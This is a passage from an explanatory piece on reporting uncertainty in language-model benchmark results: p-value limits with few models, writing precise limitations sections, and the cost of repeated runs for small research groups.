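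The appendix also explains a p-value that could mislead readers. One of Zhang and colleagues' tests uses only the ranking of the six models. There are 20 ways to divide six models into two groups of three, and in two of them every model in one group ranks above every model in the other. The lowest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10. The test gave this value, which a hurried reader might take as a failure to find a difference.

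This is good evidence for a claim in the last row of the table, that the training method caused the improvement, at least for this small model and training data. Zhang and colleagues say they measured variation between training seeds only for this comparison. Their tests on models 16 and 32 times larger used one training run per method, so those results could depend more on luck.

### A vague paragraph and a precise one

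For the running example, a typical limitations paragraph might read:

> Language models are stochastic, so our results may vary between runs. Performance may also depend on the prompt and other settings. Future work should explore these factors.

All of this is true, but it would be equally true of almost any other evaluation. It gives no idea whether A's lead could disappear on a second run. A precise version, with a few invented details, could read:

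> Each model answered the 500 items once, on 12 October 2026, at temperature 0.7 with answer-sampling seed 7. A scored 74% and B 69%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.8 to 9.2 points, comes from a paired comparison of the stored marks. It accounts for the random choice of items from our question bank and the randomness of one answer per item, but not for other prompts, later versions of the models or retraining. We did not repeat the run, so we cannot say which items either model solves reliably. Four of A's answers and nine of B's reached the 2,000-token limit without giving a choice, and we marked them wrong. We have released all 1,000 outputs and marks.

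The second paragraph required no new answers, and readers can use it to check their own doubts. A reader who suspects the token limit was unfair to B can work out the worst case. If, without the limit, all nine of B's cut-off answers had been right and all four of A's wrong, A's lead would shrink from 5 points to 3.2.

### When repeated runs cost too much

Many small groups say they can't afford repeated runs. The seriousness of this objection depends on the test. If an answer in the running example costs one cent, a second run of both models costs $10. If a coding agent costs $1 per task, one run of two agents on 500 tasks costs $1,000, and the nine runs of each agent needed to detect a two-point improvement reliably would cost $9,000. Training is often even more expensive.

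Requiring several runs for every result would therefore favour large companies, and could push small groups towards tests with few items, where scores vary most. The International Network advises evaluators to balance the number of trials against their budget, but says it is still an open question what those with limited resources should prioritise.

The two papers above show that some repetition is feasible. Aali and colleagues report that their most expensive prompt search cost less than $10. Repeating the MIPROv2 search for Llama with a few new seeds would have been cheap, although testing each new prompt would have cost more. Zhang and colleagues had no research funding. They used a shared university cluster, and the first author personally paid for other costs such as API access. They repeated the training only for their smallest model, which a group without a cluster could not have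 done. This is a sensible compromise, though the variation at that size may not match that of larger models.

The team could also rerun A once on a random 100 of the 500 items, which would take a fifth of the original run's compute. If about 20 marks changed, the team could report that A's full score would vary between runs with a standard deviation of roughly 1.1 to 1.7 points. Without any rerun, the team can still do a paired test on the stored marks and state what it didn't repeat.

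Cost is a good reason for lacking some evidence, but it doesn't make the remaining evidence stronger. A group that can afford only one training run per method can still publish a sound comparison of the two resulting models, but it should leave out the claim that one method is better or present it as a hypothesis. Claims about methods usually attract more interest than claims about two particular models, so this restriction is fair only if reviewers reward careful wording, as NeurIPS asks them to.

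Releasing the outputs for every item lets a group with more money rescore them or add new runs later, but small groups can't count on that. In the records Reuel and colleagues collected, only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party.
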